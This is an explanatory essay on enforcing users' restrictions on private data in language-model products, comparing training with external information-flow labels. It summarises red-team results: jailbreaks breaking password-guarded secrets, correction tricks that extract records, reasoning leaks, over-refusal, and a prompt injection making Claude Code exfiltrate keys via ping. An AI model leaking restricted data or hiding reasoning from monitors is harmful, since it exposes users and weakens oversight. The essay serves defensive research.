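# Making a user's restrictions on specific data bind a language model's later outputs

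## What a sticky policy does, and what a language model lacks

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. People often give private data to products built on such models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They might share a payslip they don't understand or a hospital letter they have to answer. Often they add a restriction, which is a condition, stated in ordinary words, on how the model may use a specific piece of data. A restriction binds only if it governs everything the model writes afterwards, even long after the user has stopped thinking about it.

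Access control researchers developed the sticky policy in the early 2000s for a similar problem. It is a machine-readable rule that travels with data and that whoever receives the data must enforce. A restriction typed into a chat carries no such requirement. The three main ways to help enforce it are training the model to honour restrictions, having the surrounding software label the data and track where it goes, and inspecting each output before releasing it.

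Suppose a user pastes in a blood test result that points to an overactive thyroid and writes, "Use this only for the letter to my doctor; nothing my employer sees may mention it." The model drafts the letter, and the conversation moves on to a recipe and then a spreadsheet. Forty turns later, the user asks for an email to a manager requesting a morning's leave. The user has not repeated the restriction and may not remember making it. Such an email is generally better if it gives a reason, and the thyroid result is the best reason in the conversation. Asking for time off "for a medical appointment" is probably fine, but if the draft says "for an appointment at the endocrinology clinic", the manager could infer much of the result from an online search, even though the email never mentions it.

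Restrictions differ in what they limit, and the difference decides what anyone enforcing them has to know.

| What it limits | In a user's words | What an enforcer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Only for the letter to my doctor" | What task the output serves |
| Recipient | "Nothing my employer sees" | Who will read the output, at first or second hand |
| Form | "Summarise it, but don't quote it" | How closely the output follows the original wording |
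| Time | "Not after today" | The date, and which outputs draw on the data |
| Storage | "Don't keep this" | Every place where a copy sits |

The user with the thyroid result restricted both the purpose and the recipients in one sentence. A leave email that gives the diagnosis breaks both restrictions, while a message about the result to the user's sister breaks only the purpose restriction. If the user later includes the letter to the doctor in a sick-pay claim, it reaches the employer even though the model wrote it for the permitted purpose. Recipients and dates are comparatively easy to check, because software can compare one address or date with another. Purpose is harder to check, because the same sentence about thyroid hormone could appear in a letter to a doctor or in an insurance form, and you couldn't tell which from its wording.

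Under the theory of contextual integrity, the same fact may go to a doctor and not to a manager because a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, and secrecy has no value for its own sake. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines such a norm by five parameters: the subject, whom the information is about; the sender; the recipient; the type of information; and the transmission principle, the condition under which the information flows, such as "in confidence" or "with the patient's consent". The subject stays the same between the letter and the leave email, and so does the type of information if the email includes the diagnosis. The recipient changes, and the confidence that covers a patient's dealings with a doctor no longer applies. Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because survey experiments found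 that people interpret a description in different ways when one is missing. She has also become "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need another parameter for use, which American health and finance privacy rules often cite. "Only for the letter" is a limit on use. A user's restriction can be stricter than the norms of any setting, so the theory cannot replace the restriction, but it can supply a sensible default for the many cases that the restriction does not cover.

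### How a sticky policy binds

Karjoth and colleagues proposed in 2002 that a person's privacy preferences should travel with the personal data they concern, so that every later holder could enforce them. They gave no method for firmly attaching the preferences to the data. In *Sticky Policies* (2011), Pearson and Casassa Mont describe an encryption-based method they had been developing at HP Labs in Bristol since 2003. One of their examples is a health record that passes from a hospital to a research institution and then to a research team. The patient wants only research teams to have the record, wants them to delete it after three years, and wants to be told whenever someone passes it on. A policy can also name the permitted purposes, restrict the data to certain machines or networks, and list the outside bodies the patient trusts to oversee access.

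The scheme has three parties: the user, a service provider that wants the data, and an independent trust authority that decides whether the provider gets the key. For the thyroid result, the scheme works as follows.

1. The user's software writes out the policy, generates a fresh key K and encrypts the result with it. Without K the result is unreadable.
2. The software computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It joins K to the hash, encrypts the pair so that only the trust authority can open it, and signs the sealed pair with the user's private key. The provider then receives the policy, the sealed pair and the encrypted result. In symbols, the last two are Enc(authority, K ‖ h(policy)), with the user's signature, and Enc(K, result).
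3. The provider, which can so far read only the policy, forwards the policy and the sealed pair to the authority and states that it is willing to comply.
4. The authority opens the pair and checks whether the provider meets the policy's conditions. A signed promise may be enough. If the policy demands more, the authority can consult a blacklist or test remotely what software the provider is running. It logs whatever the provider has promised.
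5. If the checks succeed, the authority encrypts K and the hash again, this time so that only the provider can open them, and sends them over. The provider recovers K, compares the hash with the policy in its hands, and decrypts the result.

Pairing K with the hash makes the policy stick. If a provider discards the policy package, it gets no key, and if it substitutes a laxer policy, the new text's hash won't match the one the user signed.

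Pearson and Casassa Mont add several refinements. The user's software can encrypt separate fields under separate keys, so that a booking desk can read the patient's name but not the result. It can also split K among several authorities so that any agreed number of them, but no fewer, can rebuild it. A provider that passes the data on may add its own conditions to the user's, and both sets then apply to the next provider. Their design in EnCoRe, a British research project on consent, also included a registry of where each person's data had gone, so that later holders could be told when a user changed their mind. Privacy Patterns' *Sticky Policies*, an entry in an online catalogue of privacy designs, lists among the method's drawbacks that a policy may be difficult to update once several copies of the data exist.

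The provider publishes a list of the policies it can support, which Pearson and Casassa Mont call a "Manifesto". The user picks from this list and fills in the time until deletion, the purposes, and the parties to exclude. Software can easily interpret these policies, but users can't express a wish that falls outside the list. "Nothing my employer sees may mention it" would presumably become an entry for the employer on a list of excluded parties. That entry would stop the employer from obtaining the file, but it wouldn't stop a permitted reader from mentioning the diagnosis to the employer.

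Encryption could not prevent this either. Once the provider has K, it has the data in plain text. Pearson and Casassa Mont write that "the binding is broken" from then on, and the provider can do things with the data that the policy forbids. *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003), an earlier version of the work, described its enforcement as "strong but not impregnable". After decryption, compliance depends on the provider's own systems, its promise, and the prospect that an auditor will read the log. In their 2011 paper, Pearson and Casassa Mont consider tools that protect data after decryption and find that they scale badly or require too much of the provider's hardware and operating system.

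A language model starts at this point. In any ordinary product, it can't write a letter about a blood test that it has only in encrypted form, so it reads the result in plain text, with the user's permission. Encryption can keep the result from a company that has no reason to see it, but not out of an email written by a program that has already properly read it. Sticky policies show clearly what binding involves, but the part still unsolved in 2011 is the part that matters most for language models.

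### What happens to a restriction in a chat

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers learned in training and are the same for every user. Typing a restriction does not change them. The restriction goes into the context window, the limited text that the model can read when it writes its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what shares this space: the messages so far, documents and images, the results of any tools, the reply in progress, and the system prompt (instructions that a product's operator places before the user's messages). The newest Claude models take up to a million tokens, or fragments of words, so forty turns of ordinary chat fit easily. The leave email can therefore go wrong even while the restriction is still in the window.

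The model retains nothing of the conversation between replies. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a paper on coding assistants, describes how the application sends the system prompt, the tool definitions and the complete history to the model again for each new reply. When the request for the leave email arrives, the model therefore receives one long text containing the blood test, the restriction, the recipe, the spreadsheet and the request, in that order. The restriction refers to the blood test only through the word "this", which the model has to interpret. No identifier connects the two passages, and no hash would reveal a change to either. If the application left the restriction out of the next call, the model could still read the blood test. Under a sticky policy, by contrast, a provider without the policy package could not read the data.

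Operators are in much the same position as users. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) calls the system prompt "the primary instrument of behavioral control". OpenDev, the software it describes, builds that prompt by joining sections of text, one group of which contains the safety rules. An operator can add an instruction there to keep all health data from employers. This instruction will be more prominent than the user's, but it is also prose, and the model still has to determine which later passages count as health data.

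Model developers do rank instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has an authority level, and the model should favour the higher authority when instructions conflict. This helps when a user asks for something that the operator has forbidden. It does not help much with the leave email, because the restriction and the request come from the same user. The scheme also ranks only instructions, so the blood test has no rank, and nothing about its place in the transcript marks it as data whose use is restricted.

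Two further mechanisms, compaction and memory, move text around without the user's involvement. In a long conversation, the product may use compaction, which replaces the earlier turns with a short summary so that the rest fits in the context window. In the process that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes the summary, so the restriction lasts only if the summary includes it. With memory, a product saves notes from one conversation and gives them to the model in later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that compiles such notes from many chats. Its examples of instructions that the system should follow include "don't bring up Stan again", which is a restriction on data about Stan. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the control that ChatGPT offers for this purpose, "Don't mention this again", only reduces future references to an item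 and leaves the original source in place.

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools such as email, files and databases. It does this with tool calls, which are structured requests to run one of those tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces the name of a tool and a set of arguments, other software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. If the user's assistant can send mail, that software receives the leave email as a request with the manager's address in one field and the message in another. A program that understands no English can read the address, look up a rule and refuse to send. This is the closest equivalent here to the trust authority, which also stands between a request and its fulfilment. A plain chat has no such point of control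 because the user copies the draft into a mail program, and the chat product has to infer who will read it from the wording of the request alone.

The software around the model therefore matters as much as the model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the model as the engine and the system as the whole application built around it, including the user's input screen and any output filter. Training changes the model, whereas labels and output checks are parts of the system and can still be applied to a tool call even if the restriction had no effect on what the model generated.

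### Five tasks for any mechanism

In the sticky-policy scheme, the user's software writes the rule and attaches it to the data, the authority checks it, and the registry tracks the copies. In a chat, all of this depends on how the model reads a transcript. A better mechanism would have to capture the restriction, attach it to the right data, carry it forward, extend it to anything derived from that data, and enforce it at the moment of output. No one has yet built a system that does all this reliably. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that there is no way to state a privacy policy over an agent's whole workflow and guarantee its enforcement from end to end.

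Capturing a restriction means noticing that the user has made one and deciding what it covers. Pearson and Casassa Mont avoid most of the difficulty by having users choose from a menu. People in a chat use their own words, which leave gaps. The software must either ask the user or guess whether "my employer" includes the company's occupational health nurse or a colleague who is also a close friend, and whether "mention" includes a hint.

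Encryption makes the second task trivial, since the policy covers exactly what K encrypts. In a conversation the boundary is vague. The user may have pasted the blood test together with a covering note that gives the date of the next appointment, and it is unclear whether "this" includes the note. Ten turns later the user may type that the thyroid trouble makes it hard to concentrate on the spreadsheet. The blood test shows the same thyroid trouble, but this time the user typed the fact and attached no condition to it.

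The restriction also has to carry over from the first turn to the fortieth, and possibly into a summary, a saved memory, or the instructions to another agent that takes over part of the work. Each of these steps copies the data, and a copy without the restriction can be used for anything. A sticky policy stays attached to every encrypted copy. A chat product would need either an equivalent mechanism outside the transcript or a model that reliably repeats the restriction whenever it repeats the data.

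The fourth task, extension, has the least precedent in the sticky-policy scheme, which protects encrypted fields that a reader either gets or does not. A language model turns data into other data with every reply. The letter to the doctor contains the result in new words, and so does a summary of the letter. Statements that are harmless separately can also reveal the result when combined. Nissenbaum retells a story of Ruth Gavison's in which a priest lets slip that the first person to confess to him was a murderer, and a party guest then greets the priest warmly and introduces himself as his first confessor. Only the two remarks together identify the guest as the murderer. The established technique for following such derivations is information-flow control, which tracks labels as software copies and combines data.

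The restriction should not extend to everything derived from the restricted data. The user needs the morning off because of the thyroid result, so the request for leave derives from that data. On the strictest reading, the model could not write the email at all, which is plainly not what the user meant. A workable mechanism has to let the model disclose the need for leave but not the reason for it, and the user's sentence does not specify where to draw the line between the two.

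Finally, enforcement has to happen later than it does in Pearson and Casassa Mont's scheme. Their authority can withhold the key when someone asks to read the data, but here the model must read the data at the first turn to write the letter. The decision must instead be made for each output, just before the text reaches a reader, and the answer depends on who that reader is. The doctor's letter needs the thyroid result, while the email to the manager must omit it. A mechanism that suppressed the result everywhere would keep it from the employer but make the doctor's letter useless.

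## The case for training models to honour restrictions

The argument for training is that the language model is usually the only part of a chat product that can interpret a restriction written as a sentence, so anyone who wants restrictions to bind should work on the model. A mail program can block everything sent to the manager's address, but it can't detect that "an appointment at the endocrinology clinic" gives the thyroid result away. A language model can connect endocrinology with thyroids and estimate what the manager would infer.

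The user wrote the one-sentence restriction with only a letter and an employer in mind. The next month, they might have a fitness-for-work form to complete, or a message to send to a group chat that includes two colleagues. A rule written in advance covers these cases only if its author thought of them, but a model can apply the user's original sentence to each one, as a discreet secretary would.

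An answer can also disclose restricted data by inference, without stating it. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, asked models yes-or-no questions about another person's record, such as whether that person had a particular diagnosis. A correct "yes" discloses the diagnosis, but a filter that searches for names and numbers would let it through because the word contains neither. Whatever enforces the restriction has to understand the question to recognise the disclosure.

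A product also can't always avoid the problem by keeping the data away from the model. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of an agent that can search all of a user's files. The search returns whatever is relevant, and the same document can contain both private information and information the agent needs. Lan also cites earlier findings of a sharp gap between how models answer questions about privacy and how they behave as agents. If models often answer correctly but fail to act accordingly, training is a natural remedy.

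Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to judge, and its grasp of language helps here too. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, 2025) used models' explanations of their decisions to find ambiguities in a situation. Resolving them raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. A model could likewise ask the user who counts as "my employer".

### A general habit, or one user's restriction in the weights

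A developer can train a model once, before release, to obey whatever restrictions appear in its context window. The sentence about the thyroid result then stays in the transcript, and the weights encode only a general tendency to obey such restrictions. A more radical approach would train the thyroid restriction itself into the weights, so that it would hold even if the sentence disappeared from the transcript. This is impractical in the middle of a conversation, though it sounds closer to a sticky policy.

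All users share the same weights, so changing them for one person could affect a stranger who wants help understanding a thyroid test. A private copy of the weights would avoid this but would be expensive. Training also takes time, and the restriction has to hold from the next reply. If the user later decides that the manager may know after all, someone has to train the model again and then test whether the old behaviour is gone. Training on the restriction would probably also mean training on the blood test, which would create another copy of data the user may have asked the product not to keep.

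Researchers have tried a version for organisations that needs fewer resources. It uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that software loads on top of the shared ones. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes two such systems. Permissioned LLMs puts records that require the same credentials into one group and controls access to each group. AdapterSwap has an adapter for each access level and combines the appropriate ones when someone uses the model, so its operator has to maintain many adapters.

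Such a design can protect knowledge that a model acquires in training. If only the payroll adapter has learned the salaries, a user whose session never loads that adapter can't extract them. The design doesn't protect the blood test, because the user pasted it into the context window, where the model can read it whichever adapter is loaded.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), by contrast, trains a single adapter to answer or refuse according to the user's role. The training examples are database questions, about half of them permitted for the assigned role. The model learns to answer permitted questions with a database query and the rest with "Access Denied". This is already a general disposition, because the role varies from one example to the next and the adapter learns to act on it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*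 (2026) rejects dividing up the weights by permission because privileged knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. Like *Permit* (2026), it instead modifies the model's internal representations during text generation.

So for restrictions typed into a chat, the proposal worth taking seriously is to give models a general disposition to honour them. Developers can do this in two main ways, by teaching models which instructions take priority or by teaching them which disclosures are proper.

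### Training an order of priority

Many restrictions fail because a later message pulls the other way. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's recent training for such conflicts. Its order of priority runs from the system message through the developer and the user down to the output of tools. They define it as a procedure that narrows down a set of acceptable replies. Let B₀ be every possible reply and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, starting from the top. Then

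Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each exercise has a high-priority instruction, a short piece of code that can grade any reply, and a gap for a lower-priority message. A second model writes an attack to fill the gap, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple, such as guarding a PIN or avoiding a banned word, so that a failure would show that the model had prioritised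 the wrong message, not that the task was too hard.

A model could do well at such exercises by refusing whenever it sees a password. Some tasks therefore include a password that the instructions mark as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average score on tests of avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

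Training GPT-5-Mini in this way raised its average score on 16 tests of priority from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved on kinds of attack and task that were absent from the training. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack both the original and the trained model, usually offering a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% of those against the trained one. Adding an output check, in which a second run of the same model looked for violations, reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1%.

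Ranking instructions by role can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same user, so the output check follows the later one. A request for a leave email causes no conflict, since an email that omits the diagnosis satisfies both instructions. But suppose the user writes, "Explain to my manager why I need the morning off." Under the output check's rule, this could cancel the restriction, although the user may have forgotten it. The later message is often the better guide to what someone wants, but it is weak evidence that they no longer want something kept secret. A well-trained model should ask whether the restriction still applies.

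*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes another way to produce training examples. Running a program for each of two text-processing instructions produces one reply that follows the higher-ranking instruction and one that follows the lower-ranking one. Like the OpenAI exercises, these examples involve conflicts between instructions of different rank, so neither set directly teaches a model to uphold a user's restriction when the same user later makes a request that conflicts with it.

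### Rewarding proper disclosures

A model can avoid all improper disclosures by saying nothing useful, so Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for disclosing what a task needs as well as penalising improper disclosures. They trained on 590 of about 700 synthetic examples. GPT-4 wrote the examples in stages. It started from a setting such as healthcare and a principle such as consent, then added a task, a sender and a recipient, and finally wrote a realistic conversation that mixed the necessary and forbidden details.

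If A is the set of keywords that the reply needs and D the set that it must omit, the reward is

R = (share of A that appears) − (share of D that appears),

or −1 if the reply lacks the required format. Suppose the leave email needs the date and the length of the absence and must omit "thyroid" and "blood test". An email with both necessary facts and neither forbidden one scores 1. Adding "thyroid" lowers the score to 0.5. A blank email scores 0, exactly the same as one that discloses everything. For each task, the training program samples several replies and makes those that beat the group's average more likely.

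Lan and colleagues then tested the models on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark in which agents use tools such as email in sensitive situations. The table gives the leakage rate among helpful replies only, because a model that refuses every task would otherwise look safe. The middle column shows the effect of prompting the model to reason about whether each detail is appropriate to share.

| Model | Original | Prompt only | Prompt and training |
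|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

This is a large effect for a few hundred artificial examples, and it carried over to longer and quite different tasks. But about three in ten helpful replies still contained a leak. The models were small even for 2025, and the larger ones that Lan and colleagues tested leaked less before any such training.

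The reward can miss disclosures. A leave email that mentions "the endocrinology clinic" would earn full marks because it contains neither forbidden keyword. Lan calls the keyword reward "simple and auditable but coarse" and suggests using a trained reward model or a language model as judge. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) develops this idea with human annotations. In one version, a judge model compares pairs of replies using people's comments on the same task. In another, a reward model learns from the annotations and then scores new replies without seeing any annotations. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used legal verdicts instead, rewarding a model for correctly deciding whether European or American rules permitted a use of data. Average accuracy reached 88.3%, against 79.7% for the starting model, though most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement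 learning began.

A single score also says little about which words in a reply were wrong. The method SELFCI, which *It Takes Two* (2026) introduces, gives guidance on every token. It starts from a definition of the ideal. Let π be the model's probabilities for what to write next, T the task, A the information that the task needs and D the information that it should not disclose. Then ideally

π(· | A, D, T) = π(· | A, T).

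The thyroid result should not affect the leave email, even though the model can read it. Training models directly to meet this condition made them more discreet but considerably less useful. Removing the forbidden facts doesn't teach a model how to use the permitted ones.

SELFCI therefore has the model write explanations of why the task needs each permitted item and why each forbidden item should stay out. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One reads the explanations for the permitted items, and the other reads those for the forbidden items. The model in training sees no explanations and learns to match both teachers at once by minimising

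λ · KL(π ‖ π_allow) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π_disallow),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and λ sets the balance, normally one half. The best compromise gives a word a high probability only if both teachers find it reasonably likely. "Thursday morning" would pass, while "thyroid" would fail with the second teacher.

On held-out examples from Lan and colleagues' data, SELFCI raised the share of Qwen3-4B's replies that contained everything necessary and nothing forbidden from 26.0% to 57.3%. The keyword reward raised it only to 26.9%. SELFCI also did better on CIMemories, a benchmark in which a model's store of personal facts grows from task to task. After 48 tasks, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had improperly disclosed about 26% of the attributes at least once without further training, about 21% with the keyword reward, and under 5% with SELFCI.

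That is the best published result for training in this area, but the gain varies across benchmarks. On PrivacyLens, the same SELFCI-trained model still leaked in 47.1% of cases, down from 56.6%. *It Takes Two* notes that the training data were synthetic and every item was clearly labelled, and that the tests scored only final replies.

The evidence is also indirect for a user's restrictions because these methods teach models the norms of familiar settings, such as keeping medical history out of a restaurant booking, and a user's restriction can be stricter than those norms. Lan leaves policies for individual users to future work and suggests that developers could adapt the reward by replacing its lists of required and restricted items. A model with better judgement about disclosure would probably also follow explicit restrictions better, but these experiments did not test this.

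### Passwords and indirect questions

In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested models on very simple, explicit conditions. In each of 500 scenarios, the model received a system prompt containing a secret and a password, with instructions to reveal the secret only to a user who supplied the password and never to reveal the password itself.

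GPT-4o withheld the secret from every user without the password, but it also refused about one in six users who had it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, withholding the secret from 99.8% of users without the password and giving it to 95.4% of those with it. The researchers then wrapped the requests in a standard jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. With the jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash protected the secret only 40.4% of the time. GPT-4o still protected it every time, but gave it to just 37.8% of users with the right password. GPT-4o seems to have learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack, which is different from checking whether the user has the password.

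Those models are now old. Otroshi Shahreza's tests from November 2026 cover newer models, but only ones with downloadable weights, not the leading commercial systems. The system prompt contained invented records for three people and an instruction to disclose each record only to the person it concerned, and to nobody else, "not even partially, translated, summarised or in another format". The user then tried to get someone else's data with ordinary requests of one or two sentences.

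Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model, complied with 4% of direct requests for protected data. When the user instead gave a wrong social security number and asked the model to correct it, the model supplied the right one or otherwise leaked the record 95% of the time. Adding an instruction never to confirm or correct such details lowered this only to 88%. Google's Gemma 4 31B never leaked the record in response to the same trick. Supporters of training can fairly take this as evidence that the failure is not inherent in language models. But the same restriction may protect a user's data almost completely in one product and hardly at all in another.

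Even Gemma had trouble with inference. When asked whether another person was born before the user, it answered correctly in 96% of the cases that Otroshi Shahreza reports. Refusals can also give facts away. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B declined to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. Most of the others without one got a plain "no", so anyone who knew the pattern could learn a good deal from a refusal. The argument for training depends on a model's ability to handle inferences of this kind, which current training does not reliably produce.

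### Leaks in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can honour a restriction in the answer while breaking it in the reasoning. In an example from Sam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to withhold a campfire story from anyone without the password. It refused to tell the story, but the summary of its reasoning contained both the story's title and the password.

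*Leaky Thoughts* (2025) reports that most models followed an instruction to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so most often, at 5%. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests of newer models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found that some conclusions that models put together from separate fragments also appeared only in the reasoning.

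A model may need to consider the thyroid result in order to leave it out of the email, and noting it in the reasoning is arguably harmless if the reasoning stays private. But some products display the reasoning, keep it in logs or return it to the model in a later turn, and an attacker can sometimes extract it with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the model reads. If the user writes the leave email on a work account, the employer might be able to read the log.

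Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training as a solution in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. They trained models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, for example as a bullet-point plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy. The weights that worked best for the reasoning made the answers worse, so they used one adapter for the reasoning and another for the answer. Switching between them took negligible time.

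Training raised Qwen3 14B's privacy score on the password tests from 41.2% to 93.1%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, got worse, and success at mathematics fell for every model, from 45.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3 14B. Puerto and colleagues attribute part of the loss to their small training set. They avoided reinforcement learning on the reasoning, the most obvious way to reduce these leaks, because earlier work had shown that penalising what a model writes there can teach it to hide misbehaviour, which would deprive developers of a way to monitor it.

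### When harmless training undoes privacy

Any later change to a model's weights can damage a disposition stored in them. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privacy Collapse* how severe the damage can be. They wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant and paired each with two equally effective responses. In one, the assistant asked before looking in the user's emails or files. In the other, it used whatever was relevant without asking, which was proper in that setting. They then fine-tuned (further trained) six finished models on one version or the other. Five were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and the sixth was Llama 3 8B.

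The models trained to help without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their initial accuracy on PrivacyLens and about 15% on CIMemories, even though no training example contained a privacy violation. GPT-4o mini lost up to 98.1% on PrivacyLens. The models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy on privacy tests.

Ordinary datasets had a milder effect. GPT-4o mini lost 24.3% of its accuracy on PrivacyLens after training on conversations that show empathy, 17.1% after customer-support exchanges, and 20.2% even after computer code that prints its internal variables. School mathematics had almost no effect. After training on the empathetic and support data, two models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, and they kept their general knowledge. A company that fine-tuned a model to be warmer with its customers could therefore run the usual checks without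 noticing the loss of privacy.

Goel and colleagues also put up to 256 examples of the over-helpful behaviour into the context window, without changing the weights, and found no significant loss of privacy. The damage came from training, which is a disadvantage of relying on a disposition rather than on a rule in separate software that stays the same when someone retrains the model.

Trainers can answer that the control models show the collapse is avoidable, and that developers should test contextual privacy after every round of training. Repairs have been only partial. Removing the most damaging tenth of the empathetic conversations reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. When half the office examples came from the cautious version, its loss was still 65%. Ordinary development can have similar effects before release. Otroshi Shahreza tested Apertus 8B after successive stages of its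 training and found that it leaked records in 71%, then 82%, then 97% of tests that asked it to correct a wrong detail. For the 70B version, one of the same stages reduced leaks on direct requests from 32% to 4%, so a single test could easily have misled developers.

### What a probability can guarantee

Training makes a leak less likely in each reply, but a restriction has to hold in all of them. Suppose a model wrongly mentions the thyroid result in one reply in a thousand. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 4% over forty replies and 63% over a thousand. Real failures are not independent, since a wording that causes a leak once will probably cause one again. This helps most users, because the risky wording may never come up, but a low average leak rate offers little protection against someone who is looking for that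 wording. Only about 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded against the model that Guo and colleagues had trained, yet persistent attackers succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, the success rate kept climbing.

In the leave email example, the user has forgotten a sentence and there is no attacker. Benchmarks full of attempts to trick the model probably overstate the danger in that case. They are a better guide to the danger for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

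Training a model to honour restrictions can lower the rate of improper disclosures in situations that nobody listed in advance, including paraphrases and hints, more broadly than rules or keyword filters can. But a disclosure rate measured in testing is an average over the test cases. It doesn't guarantee that the next email will leave out the user's thyroid result, and it may no longer apply after the developer updates the model. Training also can't make a model follow a restriction it never receives. If a summary drops the restriction, the model can at best rely on its general sense of what employers should know.

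Sam and colleagues conclude that agents should rely on external mechanisms, such as a tool that verifies the password, and perhaps should have no access to confidential information. But a model needs that access to write to the doctor about a blood test. Lan regards training and outside safeguards as complementary. The trust authority in a sticky-policy scheme withholds a key unless its conditions are met, however persuasive the request. The leave email would need similar protection from software outside the model that has a record of the restriction on the thyroid result and can block the message.

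## The case for enforcing restrictions with labels outside the model

Supporters of labels assume that the model will sometimes fail. It may misread the restriction, a stranger's email may deceive it, or it may simply give the manager the best reason in the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that software should treat a model as an operating system treats any program it runs. The program may request anything, but the system grants only what the rules allow. A better model helps, but security must not rely on the model alone.

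A component called a reference monitor applies the rules. It has to examine every request before other software carries it out, and the model must have no way around it. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds an insecure flow of information in all of them. In one, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but ran the network command "ping" without asking. A prompt injection in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out inside a ping request. The argument also covers cases with no attacker, because the monitor should block a forbidden action whether it results from manipulation, a model's mistake or a misaligned goal. It should therefore also block a leave email that mentions the thyroid result.

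To recognise such an email, the monitor needs to know where its text came from, which information-flow control can record.

### Labels as sets of permitted recipients

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning formalised information-flow control mathematically in 1976. In her model, every piece of data has a security class, and data may move only to a place whose class is at least as restrictive. Anything a program computes from several inputs gets a class at least as restrictive as that of each input. The model suits an organisation in which one authority decides what is secret. In 1997, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov adapted it for people who share no such authority. Each owner of the data lists the readers they permit, and only people on every owner's list may read the data.

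Suppose the user permits {user, doctor} to read the blood test and the clinic permits {user, doctor, nurse}. Only the user and the doctor can read it, because only they are on both lists. The user can give the nurse access by adding the nurse to the user's list, which is a declassification. If the user adds a sister, she still can't read the test until the clinic adds her too.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduce such a label to a single set, the people who may receive the data. If L(x) is the set for a text x, and R is the set of people a message is going to, two rules do most of the work:

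L(text made from x and y) = L(x) ∩ L(y)

Release the text only if R ⊆ L(text).

The table applies the first rule to the thyroid example, with four people in it.

| Text | Made from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | Original | {user, doctor} |
| Date of the absence | Original | {user, doctor, sister, manager} |
| Work spreadsheet | Original | {user, manager} |
| Letter to the doctor | Blood test and date | {user, doctor} |
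| Leave email with the reason | Blood test and date | {user, doctor} |
| Leave email without the reason | Date | {user, doctor, sister, manager} |
| Spreadsheet note blaming the illness for a delay | Blood test and spreadsheet | {user} |

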